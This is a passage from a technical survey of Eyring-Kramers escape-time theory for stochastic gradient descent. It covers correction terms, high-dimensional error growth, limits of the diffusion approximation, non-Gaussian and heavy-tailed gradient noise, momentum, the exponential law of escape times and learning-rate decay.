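Helffer, Klein and Nier proved that in any fixed number of dimensions the corrections form a series in whole powers of ε. Helffer and Nier (2006), in *Quantitative analysis of metastability in reversible diffusion processes via a Witten complex*, extended this to diffusions that stop at the edge of a bounded region. In place of 1 + O(√ε |ln ε|), they have

1 + c₁ε + c₂ε² + …

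Their theorem is about the small eigenvalues of the diffusion's generator, and the mean exit time follows from these. Once a run has stayed in the region long enough that the distribution of its position no longer depends on where it started, its mean remaining time there is exactly the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue, in suitable units.

According to a footnote in the second part of *Metastability in reversible diffusion processes* (2005), the full expansion requires a loss that can be differentiated any number of times, whereas the 2004 theorem requires only three continuous derivatives. With only three, the corrections may not be whole powers of ε. For example, adding a term |t|^(7/2) at the minimum produces a correction proportional to ε^(3/4).

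The series is also not meant to be summed to the end. For the quartic double well it begins

1 + 1.5ε + 7.1ε² + 59ε³ + 711ε⁴ + …

At ε = 0.05 the terms shrink until about the sixth and then grow, so adding more of them eventually makes the estimate worse.

Helffer and Nier also cover runs that end on a slope instead of at a pass. This is the situation in experiments that count a run as escaped once it has moved a set distance or exceeded a set loss. With one parameter and an exit at b, where the loss is still rising, the mean time is

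( √(2πε/L″(x)) / L′(b) ) · e^((L(b) − L(x))/ε),

again with corrections in whole powers of ε. The prefactor now depends on the noise, so an experimenter who fits the classical formula to such data will slightly misjudge the barrier.

### Low barriers

In the table, the formula is more accurate at H/ε = 1 than at H/ε = 2.5. This is a coincidence, because the ratio of exact to predicted time rises above 1 and then falls below it as the noise grows. The first-order correction fails at lower noise than the formula does, and it already overshoots at H/ε = 1.

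For very strong noise, the exact mean time in this well is close to 2.56ε^(−3/4), which goes to zero as ε grows, but the formula never gives less than its prefactor, 4.44. In the earlier SGD example, with γ = 0.1 and a prefactor of 12.6, the formula gives at least 126 steps, however small the batch.

The starting point also matters when the barrier is low. Starting at u = −0.5, halfway to the saddle, shortens the exact mean time by 2% at H/ε = 5 and by 11% at H/ε = 1. A formula that uses only the curvatures at x and z can't account for this. The theorem doesn't rule out such errors, because it doesn't bound the error at any particular value of H/ε.

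### Many parameters at fixed noise

An error of a fraction of a percent per direction is negligible in one dimension, but it compounds across the many directions of a network. Suppose that 1,000 directions across the path have curvature 1 at both the minimum and the saddle, and that near the minimum, but not near the saddle, the loss has an extra term ¼t⁴ in each of them, where t is the displacement along that direction. At ε = 1/256, the formula overstates the width of the well by 0.29% in each direction, which makes the predicted time too long by a factor of 18. With a million such directions, the factor would be about 10¹²⁵³.

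In this example the formula is accurate only if dε is small, which is a much stronger condition than small ε. The error can be even larger if quartic terms couple the directions, because the number of pairs of directions grows like d².

The constant in the 2004 proof also grows with d. For the lower bound on the capacity, Bovier and colleagues use a box whose sides shrink like 1/√(d − 1). Keeping the Gaussian peaks inside means enlarging the box by a factor of √(d − 1), and the bound on the cubic terms then grows like d^(3/2)√ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with a million parameters this bound is below 1 only if ε is below 10⁻¹⁸.

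Hu and colleagues raised this problem in 2017. They gave d = 10⁶ and γ = 10⁻⁴ as typical of deep networks, which makes dγ = 100. They wrote that the regime where γ goes to zero while dγ goes to infinity "lacks mathematical theory".

### What has been proved in high dimensions

Mathematicians had by then controlled the error in some high-dimensional systems, but these have a special structure. Barret and colleagues, for example, studied N particles on a ring, each in its own quartic double well and tied to its two neighbours by springs. If the springs are stiff enough, the only minima are the states with every particle at −1 or every particle at 1, and the only saddle has every particle at 0. The barrier is N/4, so they divided the potential by N to keep the barrier at ¼ for every N.

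They proved that the relative error is at most A√(ε |ln ε|³), with one constant A for every N. The uniform constant is valuable because it lets one take the limits ε → 0 and N → ∞ in either order. Sending ε to zero first and N to infinity afterwards is easy, but they point out that this gives no information about a large system at a fixed noise strength.

As N grows, the mean time divided by N approaches

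(2π/√2) · ∏ (μk² − 1)/(μk² + 2) · e^(1/(4ε)), with the product over k = 1, 2, 3, …,

up to the same relative error. Here μ > 1 is the stiffness of the springs relative to the minimum needed. (The published formula lacks the factor 1/√2, which comes from the direction in which all the particles move together.) For μ = 2 the product is 0.097, so the prefactor is 0.43 instead of the 4.44 of a single particle.

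The product over infinitely many directions converges to a finite correction because directions with higher k are stiffer. Their curvatures grow like k² and become nearly the same at the minimum and the saddle. The noise also hardly moves the particles along these directions. Nobody has shown that a neural network's loss has this structure, and its many near-zero curvatures suggest that it doesn't.

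Barret and colleagues had to average the mean time over starting points on the surface of a ball of radius proportional to √N around the minimum, instead of using a single starting point. This is because the 2004 argument for passing from the average to a single starting point uses inequalities whose constants depend on the dimension.

As N goes to infinity, the ring becomes a continuous elastic string that obeys the Allen-Cahn equation, a stochastic partial differential equation. *Sharp asymptotics of metastable transition times for one dimensional SPDEs* (2012) proved the Eyring-Kramers formula for a class of such equations by controlling the errors as the discretization becomes finer. *Eyring–Kramers law for the hyperbolic φ⁴ model* (2024) credits Berglund and Gentz with proving it for the Allen-Cahn equation in 2013. The lecture notes *An introduction to singular stochastic PDEs* (2019)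 explain what the last step requires, including a proof that the arrival times of the finite systems converge to those of the infinite one.

For a sheet instead of a string, the corresponding product runs over a two-dimensional grid of directions and tends to zero. The noise also makes the solution too rough to be an ordinary function. *An Eyring-Kramers law for the stochastic Allen-Cahn equation in dimension two* (2016) obtained an Eyring-Kramers law for a renormalized equation, which includes a diverging term that cancels the divergence.

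Systems of many interchangeable particles that all interact are closer to neural networks, since the neurons of a wide layer are interchangeable too. In *Free energy Wasserstein gradient flow and their particle counterparts*, Monmarché (2026) keeps the noise on each particle fixed and lets the number of particles, N, grow. The distribution of the particles then fluctuates less, and 1/N plays the role of the noise strength. The classical theorems do not apply to this limit. The barrier becomes a difference in free energy, which is the energy minus the temperature times the entropy, so the widths in the classical formula's prefactor now contribute to the barrier's height.

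Monmarché proves an Eyring-Kramers formula for toy models in which the particles' centre of mass follows its own diffusion in a fixed number of dimensions, which reduces the problem to the classical one. This reduction doesn't apply to the continuous Curie-Weiss model, a standard model of magnetism, and no one has proved even that its transition time grows exponentially.

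## Errors from replacing SGD by a diffusion

The error term in the Eyring-Kramers formula measures how far the formula is from the diffusion's true mean escape time. It does not account for the difference between the diffusion and SGD, which could take a very different time to escape with the same noise strength, or never escape at all. Dai and Zhu state their estimate, including its error term, for the diffusion alone before drawing conclusions about SGD.

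### Approximation over a fixed stretch of time

The theorems that connect the two processes compare averages. Let φ be a smooth, bounded function of the parameters. Hu and colleagues proved that, for all steps k up to T/γ,

|mean of φ(θₖ) − mean of φ(X(kγ))| ≤ Cγ,

where C may depend on φ and on the time limit T but not on γ. They assumed that the loss of every example is bounded, along with its first seven derivatives.

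Like the earlier theorem of Li and colleagues, this one holds only up to a fixed time T, and the mean escape time exceeds T when γ is small enough. Even the descent from a saddle takes too long, about log(1/γ) units of diffusion time. For this reason, Hu and colleagues warned that their rate for this descent is not a proof about SGD.

The theorem can't be used to estimate the probability of escape within the time limit, because that probability is too small compared with the error the theorem allows. In the earlier example with γ = 0.1, β = 10, H = 0.02 and batches of 128, the diffusion has about a 1% chance of escaping within 20 units of time. Halving γ divides this chance by about 167, to about 0.006%, but only halves the error the theorem allows.

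The bound Cγ would also hold if the diffusion had no noise. Hu and colleagues remark that the exact form of the noise does not matter at this order, because removing it changes averages only by an amount proportional to γ. By this standard, plain gradient flow approximates SGD as well as the diffusion does, even though gradient flow never leaves a valley.

Changing the drift to −∇L − (γ/4)∇|∇L|² improves the bound to Cγ², but it does not make the diffusion better at describing rare events. Near a minimum, in a direction of curvature λᵢ, the plain diffusion has variance ε/λᵢ. SGD's variance is larger, (ε/λᵢ)/(1 − γλᵢ/2), but the improved diffusion's is smaller, (ε/λᵢ)/(1 + γλᵢ/2). At γλᵢ = 0.5, SGD's variance is 33% above ε/λᵢ and the improved diffusion's is 20% below it. This is consistent with the theorem because ε is proportional to γ, so both differences from ε/λᵢ are of order γ².

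Joining error bounds over many short intervals does not give a useful bound over a long one. It could if the diffusion converged quickly to its stationary distribution, because the effect of past errors would then fade quickly. But Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) explain in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* that the rate of convergence is exponentially small in 1/γ, so errors accumulate faster than their effects fade.

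### Why the covariance does not fix the exponent

SGD's usual position in a valley depends on the noise only through its covariance. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, simulated SGD in a parabola with a heavy-tailed and a skewed noise distribution, and the same formula for the variance fitted both. A climb to a saddle depends on more than the covariance, because the noise has to outweigh the slope on average over many steps, and the central limit theorem gives little information about averages that far from zero.

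To see what does determine the chance of a climb, take one parameter, a batch size of 1 and a constant slope m. Each step changes θ by γ(ξ − m), where ξ is the noise. Look for a number p > 0 such that

mean of e^(p(ξ − m)) = 1.

The quantity e^(pθ/γ) then has the same mean after every step. SGD either climbs a distance h, which multiplies this quantity by e^(ph/γ), or slides away downhill, which takes it to zero. For the mean to stay the same, the chance of the climb must be about e^(−ph/γ).

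For Gaussian noise of variance σ², p = 2m/σ², so the exponent is 2mh/(γσ²), which is the increase in loss, mh, divided by ε. On a curved surface, one can divide the climb into short stretches and multiply the probabilities of climbing each one. The exponent of the mean escape time then becomes (1/γ) ∫ p du, integrated from x to z.

Now let ξ be +σ or −σ with equal probability. This noise has the same variance as before, but p has to satisfy

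cosh(pσ) = e^(pm).

On gentle slopes, p is close to (2m/σ²)(1 + ⅔(m/σ)²), so the diffusion gets the exponent nearly right. At m = σ/2, p is 22% larger than for Gaussian noise. As m approaches σ, p grows without limit, and for m ≥ σ the equation has no solution. No step can go uphill there, because the noise can at most cancel the slope.

The quartic double well is steepest at u = −0.577, where its slope is 0.385. For three values of σ, the exponents in the limit of small γ are:

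| σ | Diffusion | SGD with noise ±σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 M/γ | 0.54 M/γ |
| 0.5 | 2.0 M/γ | 3.0 M/γ |
| 0.35 | 4.1 M/γ | infinite |

With σ = 0.5, γ = 0.1 and M = 1, the difference in the exponent alone makes SGD take about 30,000 times as long to escape as the diffusion. With σ = 0.35 and γ = 0.3, the Eyring-Kramers formula predicts a mean escape time of 12 million steps, but SGD started at −1 stays between −1.14 and −0.71 forever and never gets more than about a quarter of the way up the barrier. Its largest uphill step shrinks to zero as it approaches −0.71, where the slope reaches 0.35, and at this learning rate no step can jump over the steeper stretch beyond.

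Larger batches do not reduce the relative error in the exponent. Averaging M values of ±σ makes the noise closer to Gaussian, but the average still cannot exceed σ. The exponents for SGD and the diffusion are both proportional to M, so their ratio stays the same.

Other noise distributions can shorten the escape time. If the noise is skewed so that its rare large values point uphill, the exponent falls by a fraction of about (2/3) × skewness × m/σ.

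The diffusion's exponent is therefore reliable when single-example gradients vary much more than the slope of the climb. With β = 10 and a barrier of 0.02 spread over a distance of 1, the average slope is 0.6% of σ and the correction is negligible. But the noise that Mori and colleagues derived for the squared loss is a different matter. For a climb in one direction of a quadratic valley, their variance of 2L times the curvature gives

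(slope/σ)² = 1 − L(x)/L.

By the time the loss has doubled, the slope is 71% of σ, and the shape of the noise distribution matters a good deal.

### Large deviations of SGD itself

Azizian and colleagues avoided the diffusion by extending Wentzell and Freidlin's theory to discrete SGD. They assign a cost to moving at velocity v from the point θ:

c(θ, v) = max over p of [ p·v − log(mean of e^(−p·g)) ],

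where g is a batch gradient at θ. The mean of e^(−p·g) depends on the whole distribution of g. Adding up the cost along a path gives its action, and the probability that SGD stays close to the path is roughly e^(−action/γ). With isotropic Gaussian noise, the action divided by γ is the same as for the diffusion. With bounded noise, the cost is infinite at any velocity that no mixture of batch gradients can produce.

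This result also covers only a fixed stretch of time, but it estimates the logarithm of a small probability instead of bounding its absolute error, so the results for successive stretches can be combined. Azizian and colleagues looked at SGD once every 1/γ steps and showed that it spends very little time away from minima, saddles and maxima. The chance of going next from region i to region j is about e^(−Bᵢⱼ/γ), where Bᵢⱼ is the quasipotential from i to j for this action. Long runs reduce to a chain of jumps with these probabilities.

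Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, used this approach to bound the mean number of steps that SGD takes to reach a global minimum. For any tolerance δ > 0 and small enough γ,

e^((E − δ)/γ) ≤ mean number of steps ≤ e^((E + δ)/γ).

E combines the difficulties of the jumps, including those out of traps that SGD may enter on the way. With isotropic Gaussian noise and a single barrier, E/γ equals H/ε. The exponential law has therefore been proved for SGD itself in this case, and it holds approximately for Gaussian noise cut off at a large enough radius.

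These bounds do not determine the prefactor, and neither does Wentzell and Freidlin's limit for the diffusion. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.001, the bounds leave room for a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, in either direction. That margin can hide the effect of the Hessian determinants, so the bounds cannot confirm that SGD leaves a sharp minimum, in Dai and Zhu's sense, faster than a flat one with the same barrier.

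For Gaussian noise, a heuristic calculation gives some reason to expect the classical prefactor to remain correct. With one parameter and constant variance β, expanding SGD's stationary density in powers of γ shows that finite steps multiply the diffusion's density by about e^(M L′(u)²/(2β)). This factor is 1 at the minimum x and the pass z, where L′ = 0, so SGD is more likely than the diffusion to be found on the slopes but not at the pass. The calculation doesn't apply to other noise distributions.

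The theorem also has assumptions that SGD can violate:

- The noise acts in every direction at every point, which batch noise in a large network does not.
- Every jump between critical regions has a finite cost. The ±σ example with σ = 0.35 violates this.
- The noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

Expressing E through differences in loss also requires noise that can reach about twice the local gradient. Under Gaussian noise, the most likely path uphill climbs as fast as gradient descent would descend, so the noise has to cancel the gradient and then add an equal push uphill.

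The 2024 paper also considers noise whose variance grows with the loss, as in the work of Mori and colleagues. The logarithm of the loss appears again, this time in a lower bound on how hard it is to leave a minimum.

A 2025 test of the exponential law used the three-hump camel function, a standard test surface with two parameters, three minima and two saddles. Each SGD run started near the middle minimum and stopped within 0.01 of the global minimum, with 500 runs at each of several learning rates. The direct route leads over one saddle, but some runs crossed the other saddle first and fell into a deeper trap, so the distribution of escape times had two separate peaks. In the theory, E comes from the climb out of this trap, even though a run can reach the global minimum without entering it. A straight line in 1/γ with the predicted slope fitted the logarithm of the escape time with R² =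 0.97, compared with 0.99 when the slope was also fitted.

This is good evidence for the exponent, including the effect of the trap. But the noise was Gaussian, so the experiment could not show how the shape of the noise distribution matters, and fitting only the slope does not test the prefactor.

*Distribution of hitting times for dissipative random dynamical systems on R^d* (Galatolo and Chrétien, 2026) also works directly with discrete steps, but it keeps the noise fixed and shrinks the target. The mean number of steps to reach a small ball is then close to one over the ball's stationary probability. This result describes how long it takes to find a tiny target, not to cross a barrier. It also requires noise with a smooth density, which minibatch noise does not have, because batches from a finite training set give only finitely many possible gradients.

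### Escape at a finite learning rate

Practitioners often choose learning rates γ that are not small compared with the inverse of the largest curvature, so results for the limit γ → 0 may not describe their runs. Liu and colleagues solved SGD exactly in a parabolic valley for any γ at which it is stable. In 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps with curvature 1, the variance closely followed their formula and grew without bound as γ approached 2, whereas the diffusion predicts no such growth.

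Their result also changes the long-run value of Zhu and colleagues' "escaping efficiency", the mean rise in loss, which for the diffusion depends only on the total variance of the noise. For finite steps, it is

(γ/2M) Tr[ (2I − γ∇²L)⁻¹ σσᵀ ],

which is larger when the noise lies in steep directions.

For the escape over a barrier, Liu and colleagues modified the formula of Xie and colleagues, in which the noise variance equals the curvature. With one parameter, their escape rate per unit of diffusion time is

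(|λ₁(z)|/2π) · √(2/(2 − γλₑ(x))) · erf(q) · exp[ −(2MH/γ) · ( s(1 − γλₑ(x)/2)/λₑ(x) + (1 − s)/|λ₁(z)| ) ],

where q² = MH(2 − γλₑ(x))/(γλₑ(x)). As before, λₑ(x) is the curvature at the minimum and s is the fraction of the climb that uses the noise at x. The error function, erf(q), is close to 1 when the barrier is high. It allows for the part of the density that spreads beyond the valley.

Finite steps mainly change the exponent, multiplying the escape rate by e^(sMH). This factor does not depend on the learning rate. For H = 0.02 and s = ½, it is 3.6 with batches of 128 and 13 with batches of 256.

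The size of this correction is open to doubt. Liu and colleagues widened the distribution only on the lower part of the climb. In the calculation above for constant Gaussian noise, the widening is largest on the slope but vanishes at the saddle, so correcting only the lower part overstates the effect of the widening. The factors in front of the exponential also seem to be inverted. An escape rate is the flow over the barrier divided by the probability in the valley. The square root and the error function both come from that probability, so they should divide the rate instead of multiplying it. Liu and colleagues say that their corrections do not guarantee accurate coefficients, and that a precise rate may need a discrete-time version of the equation for the probability density.

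Liu and colleagues tested their formula by multiplying the loss by a factor k. This multiplies H and both curvatures by k, so the exponent in the diffusion's formula stays the same and the escape rate divided by |λ₁(z)| should be constant. Their formula also contains γλₑ(x), which grows with k, so it predicts that this ratio rises. The measured ratio did rise, but they had to multiply their predicted curve by a fitted constant to match it, so the experiment supports the trend but not the absolute rate.

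The diffusion predicts a constant only if the noise variance also grows in proportion to k. In ordinary SGD, multiplying the loss by k is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by k, so the diffusion predicts a rising curve as well. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of finite steps only if its noise variance grew in proportion to k.

### Heavy-tailed noise

If very large errors in the gradient are common enough, SGD can leave a valley in one jump. Suppose the chance that the noise exceeds r falls like r^(−α), and let the edge of the valley be a distance w away. A single step crosses the edge when the noise exceeds about w/γ. This has a probability of about (γ/w)^α per step, so the mean wait in steps is roughly

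(w/γ)^α.

The wait depends on the width of the valley, not the height of the barrier. With α = 1.5, width w = 1 and learning rate γ = 0.01, it is about 1,000 steps, and halving the learning rate raises it only to about 2,800. The batch size M also has a weak effect. One extreme example has to outweigh M − 1 ordinary ones, but each batch has M chances of drawing one, so the wait grows like M^(α − 1).

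Researchers dispute whether SGD noise has such tails. Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban reported evidence in 2019 that the variance of the gradient may be infinite. Infinite variance corresponds to α below 2, where the central limit theorem fails and sums of many errors tend to a heavy-tailed distribution instead of a Gaussian. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* attributes the apparent heavy tails to batches that are too small for the central limit theorem to take effect. It proves that the variance is finite if the data have finite fourth moments and the activation functions have bounded slopes, as common ones do.

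The paper also reports normality tests on the noise in individual weights of AlexNet and ResNet, two image classifiers, during training on CIFAR-10. More weights passed with larger batches. The count somewhat overstates how many weights had normal noise, because the test also accepted weights whose noise was zero throughout a sample, which happens when rectified linear units are inactive.

The argument for finite variance is convincing, but finite variance does not determine how SGD escapes. With α = 4, the variance is finite and the central limit theorem holds, yet for small enough γ a wait of (w/γ)⁴ steps is far shorter than one that grows exponentially in 1/γ. The paper measures closeness to a Gaussian with the Berry-Esseen theorem, which bounds the absolute error in a probability. For a batch of 128, that bound is at best about 0.04, which is far too coarse to estimate the probability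 of an event with a one-in-a-million chance per step.

A finite training set limits the size of jumps, because at any point one of its examples has the largest gradient. With γ = 0.1 and batches of 128, a single example can move SGD a distance w in one step only if its gradient is at least 1,280w. Measuring the largest single-example gradients in a valley would therefore test whether SGD escapes by jumps more directly than estimating α would.

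### Momentum

Momentum, with its parameter ξ, gives SGD a velocity as well as a position. The corresponding diffusion is

dX = V dt,
dV = −∇L(X) dt − ηV dt + √(2ηε′) dW,

where η is the friction and ε′ the noise strength. Lee, Ramil and Seo proved the Eyring-Kramers formula for this process in 2025. In *Eyring-Kramers law for the underdamped Langevin process* (Lee, Ramil and Seo, 2025), the mean escape time is

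(2π/μ) · √( |det ∇²L(z)| / det ∇²L(x) ) · e^(H/ε′), with μ = ½( √(η² + 4|λ₁(z)|) − η ).

This formula differs from the earlier one only in having μ in place of |λ₁(z)|. Here μ is the rate at which a particle with inertia moves away from the saddle. It is close to |λ₁(z)|/η when friction is strong and to √|λ₁(z)| when friction is weak. The exponent doesn't depend on friction, except through ε′ when one applies the formula to SGD.

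Kramers had found the same factor for one dimension in 1940, but the proof was difficult because the noise acts only on the velocity and the process looks different when run backwards. It is also not known whether the probability h of reaching one ball before the other is smooth enough at the balls' edges to define the capacity in the usual way. Lee and colleagues defined the capacity in a weaker sense. They first added a little noise to the position, then let it go to zero. Their theorem covers two wells joined by a single saddle. The relative error tends to zero with ε′, but they do not say how fast.

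In Dai and Zhu's approximation, one step lasts √γ units of this diffusion's time, the friction is η = (1 − ξ)/√γ, and the noise strength is ε′ = ε/(1 − ξ). The mean escape time in steps is then

The Eyring-Kramers formula estimates the mean time to leave the minimum x through the saddle z as (2π/ν) · √( |det ∇²L(z)| / det ∇²L(x) ) · e^((1 − ξ)H/ε), where ν = ½( √((1 − ξ)² + 4γ|λ₁(z)|) − (1 − ξ) ).

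A common rule of thumb treats momentum as plain SGD with a learning rate of γ/(1 − ξ). This gives the right exponent but not always the right prefactor. In the earlier example with batches of 128, three settings with the same γ/(1 − ξ) compare as follows:

| ξ | γ | Mean escape time in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 21,000 (plain SGD) |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 28,700 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 58,700 |

With more momentum, the parameters are slower to change direction at the pass, and the wait in steps becomes longer.

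The theorem assumes that the friction stays fixed as the noise vanishes. For SGD, this means that 1 − ξ must shrink like √γ as the learning rate γ falls. If ξ stays fixed, the friction grows without limit and the theorem does not apply directly. The theorem also describes a diffusion, so applying it to SGD with momentum again requires the diffusion to approximate SGD until the escape.

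## Mean escape time and the chance of escape within a training run

Wang and Zhu point out that the chance of SGD escaping before training ends depends on the distribution of escape times, which their formula does not give. Even an exact mean is not enough to find this chance in general, but when the noise is weak, the distribution has a simple form that the mean determines completely.

### The exponential law

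Divide the wait into stretches long enough for the diffusion to fall back towards x after a failed climb. Each stretch then starts in nearly the same way and has the same small chance p of containing an escape. The chance of still being in the valley after n stretches is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), and the mean wait is 1/p stretches. Hence

chance of escape by time T ≈ 1 − e^(−T/mean).

A run a tenth as long as the mean escape time has about a 10% chance of escaping. The chance is 63% for a run as long as the mean and 95% for one three times as long. Half of all runs escape within 0.69 times the mean escape time, and the standard deviation of the escape time equals its mean.

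Berglund sketches this argument and cites Day's 1983 proof that the law becomes exact as ε goes to zero. Freidlin and Koralov (2017), in *On stochastic perturbations of slowly changing dynamical systems*, describe the same property as a "lack of ageing". A run that has already spent a long time in the valley has the same expected remaining time there as a new run.

In the earlier example, with γ = 0.1 and 60,000 training examples, the flat minimum had a mean escape time ten times that of the sharp one. The chances of leaving each within 180 epochs are:

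| M | Sharp minimum | Flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | nearly 100% | 98% |
| 192 | 87% | 19% |
| 256 | 11% | 1.2% |

At M = 192, the run is longer than the mean escape time from the sharp minimum and shorter than that from the flat one, yet 13% of runs stay in the sharp minimum and 19% leave the flat one. When the mean escape times differ by a factor of ten, the chances of leaving the two minima differ by at most 70 percentage points, however long the run is.

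Day's theorem applies to a region strictly inside the valley. In *Mathematical Approaches to the Problem of Noise-Induced Exit*, Day adds that the starting point stops affecting the mean as the noise weakens, but he knew of no proof for a region bounded by the ridge. Gayrard and colleagues proved the exponential law for crossings to a target beyond the pass, provided the target includes every minimum at least as low as x. Most of their error terms shrink exponentially in 1/ε, much faster than the error in the Eyring-Kramers formula for the mean.

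One term in the theorem is a problem in high dimensions, because its decay rate has only a proven lower bound of order ε^(d−1). With ten parameters and ε = 1/256, that bound allows the term to last about 5 × 10²¹ units of time, ignoring constants, while the mean escape time in the example is 2,100. The bound is probably very pessimistic, but with it the theorem guarantees nothing at this noise strength. *Precise asymptotics of small eigenvalues of reversible diffusions in the metastable regime* (2005) sharpened the error estimates, again for the limit of weak noise.

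### Settling before leaving

The argument from repeated attempts needs the diffusion to settle within the valley much faster than it leaves. Consider only the runs that have not yet escaped. *Exit event from a metastable state and Eyring-Kramers law* (2018) explains that the distribution of their positions converges to a fixed form, the quasi-stationary distribution, which acts as a local equilibrium. If a run starts from this distribution, the survivors at any later time s have it too. Their chance of lasting another t is therefore the same as at the start:

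P(escape time > s + t) = P(escape time > s) · P(escape time > t).

Only an exponential satisfies this equation for all s and t, so the law is then exact at any noise strength. Departures from it come only from the period before the runs settle. *Eyring-Kramers exit rates for the overdamped Langevin dynamics* (2022) therefore calls an exit metastable only if it happens after the process reaches local equilibrium.

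SGD settles slowest along nearly flat directions. A direction with a curvature of 0.0001 takes 10,000 units of time to settle, which is longer than both the mean escape time of 2,100 in the SGD example and the whole run of 180 epochs.

A direction in which SGD has not settled does not affect the chance of escape if the escape rate is the same all along it. Suppose instead that half the runs are at a place where the mean wait is 1,000 units and half are where it is 20,000. At ε = 1/256, a difference of 0.012 in barrier height is enough to make the waits differ this much. Within 2,000 units, 86% of the first group and 10% of the second escape, or 48% overall. The overall mean wait is 10,500 units, and an exponential law with that mean would predict 17%. If the runs moved between the two places much faster than they escaped, they would all have the same average rate, and 65% would escape within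 2,000 units.

Among the runs that have not settled, those still in the valley are increasingly the ones in places where escape is slow, so the longer a run has stayed, the longer it is likely to remain. Xie and colleagues argued that nearly flat directions hardly matter because SGD has almost no noise in them. But weak noise makes it harder for a run to leave the place where it entered the valley, so differences in escape rate along such a direction would last even longer. Mori and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that SGD moves only in the steep directions and has reached local equilibrium there.

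### Competing neighbours

Let kᵢ be the rate of escape from a valley to neighbour i and K the sum of these rates. *Sharp asymptotics of the first exit point density* (2017) shows that, from local equilibrium, the time of departure is exponential with rate K. The next valley is i with probability kᵢ/K, whether the departure comes early or late. The chance of going directly to y by time T is therefore

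(k_y/K) · (1 − e^(−KT)).

The earlier example had two passes, with mean waits of 21,000 and 42,000 steps. Suppose only the first leads to y. SGD then goes to y two times in three. In a run of 21,000 steps, the second pass lowers the chance of going directly to y from 63% to 52%. In a run much shorter than the mean stay, other passes make almost no difference, because the chance is about k_yT whatever the other passes are.

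The sharpness of the starting minimum x affects how soon SGD leaves but not which pass it takes, because the starting well's mass cancels from the ratio of two escape rates. The noise strength does affect which pass it takes. If two passes are equally wide and have barriers of 0.02 and 0.025, SGD takes the lower one in 78% of departures with batches of 128 and in 93% with batches of 256. *Jump Markov models and transition state theory* (2016) reports a proof that Eyring-Kramers rates predict the next state correctly at low noise under certain geometric assumptions, and numerical experiments confirming that some such assumptions are necessary.

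The mean time to reach y can be misleading when a competing well is a deep trap. In the earlier example with a third well behind a high pass, the mean was 592 million steps, although only one run in 168 entered the trap. With this mean, the exponential law gives a 0.6% chance of reaching y within 3.5 million steps, but the true chance is about 63%.

### Escape without a stationary regime

In *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime* (2021), Ibayashi and Imaizumi tried to avoid assuming that SGD has reached a stationary distribution. They objected that SGD has such a distribution only for a limited class of losses, and that reaching it takes a number of steps proportional to the number of parameters. Escape theory needs only the weaker condition of local equilibrium within the valley, but nearly flat directions can delay that too.

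They start SGD at the minimum x and measure the time until it leaves a surrounding region. Their assumptions are that the loss is exactly quadratic in this region, that the noise covariance equals the Hessian at x throughout, and that the speed of the paths they consider is bounded. H is now the smallest rise in loss on the region's edge, and λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest curvatures at x. Their result is that, as γ goes to zero, (γ/M) · log(mean escape time) tends to a limit between

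2H/√λmax − A(√λmax − √λmin) and 2H/√λmax + A(√λmax − √λmin),

for some constant A. They conclude that SGD leaves sharp minima exponentially faster than flat ones, and they extend the result to discrete steps with Gaussian noise.

The theorem does not assume local equilibrium, but taking γ to zero ensures it, because the mean escape time eventually exceeds any fixed settling time. The result therefore does not give the probability of escape during a run too short for SGD to settle within the valley. If some curvatures are close to zero, the bounds are also weakest for sharp minima, where they matter most. The uncertainty is then about A√λmax, which grows with sharpness while the main term shrinks. For a sharp enough minimum, the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

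The square root of λmax appears to be a mistake. Brownian motion enters the paper's equation multiplied by the square root of the covariance, so the action should contain the inverse of the covariance, but the paper uses the inverse of the covariance's square root. Under the paper's assumptions, the correct exponent is Mr²/γ, as for the parabolic bowl discussed earlier, where r is the shortest distance from x to the edge of the region. If the loss is constant along the edge, the exponent equals 2MH/(γλmax), which has the same inverse dependence on curvature that Xie and colleagues found.

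Their experiments used a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units, trained on the Avila data by gradient descent for 1,000 epochs. From the resulting minimum, they ran SGD 100 times and averaged the number of steps it took to leave the region. They varied the sharpness by rescaling the parameters as Xie and colleagues did, and the depth by multiplying the loss. The logarithm of the mean time was close to linear in M, 1/γ, H and 1/√λmax. With isotropic noise, the mean time did not depend on sharpness.

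Correlations like these cannot distinguish 1/√λmax from 1/λmax. If the rescaling multiplies the curvatures by 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation between 1/√λmax and 1/λmax is 0.996. The experiments did use real batch noise, while the theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a model that Ibayashi and Imaizumi call "admittedly heuristic".

### Hitting a small target

For the time that discrete steps take to hit a shrinking ball B, Galatolo and Chrétien proved in September 2026 not only the mean but also an exponential law. If μ(B) is the ball's stationary probability, the chance of reaching it within n steps approaches

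1 − e^(−nμ(B)).

The proof tracks the probability that SGD has not yet entered the ball after each step. It covers Gaussian noise and some noise with heavier, exponential tails, provided that the gradient keeps pushing SGD inwards when it is far from the origin.

The exponential law assumes that SGD starts from its stationary distribution, but a training run starts from a particular point. Suppose SGD is equally likely to start in either of two valleys, crossing between them takes 45 epochs on average, and finding the ball takes one epoch once SGD is in the right valley. Half the runs then reach the ball in about one epoch and the other half take about 46 on average, so the times are far from exponentially distributed. The law holds only when the ball is so small that SGD crosses back and forth many times before finding it.

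### Learning-rate decay

Most training schedules lower the learning rate over time, which weakens the noise. If the change is slow enough for the valley to stay near local equilibrium, one can use the escape rate for the current learning rate at every step and add up the rates. With m(γ) as the mean escape time in steps at a constant learning rate γ, the chance of escape becomes

1 − exp(−Σ 1/m(γₖ)), with the sum over all steps k.

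*Rate description of Fokker-Planck processes with time dependent parameters* justifies using these frozen rates when the parameters change slowly, because the correction is proportional to the speed of the change. *Rate description of Fokker-Planck processes with time-periodic parameters* (2009) checked them numerically for a double-well potential with a periodic force. At a frequency of 0.001, the true rate was indistinguishable from the frozen one. At higher frequencies, the true rate had a lower and later peak than the frozen one.

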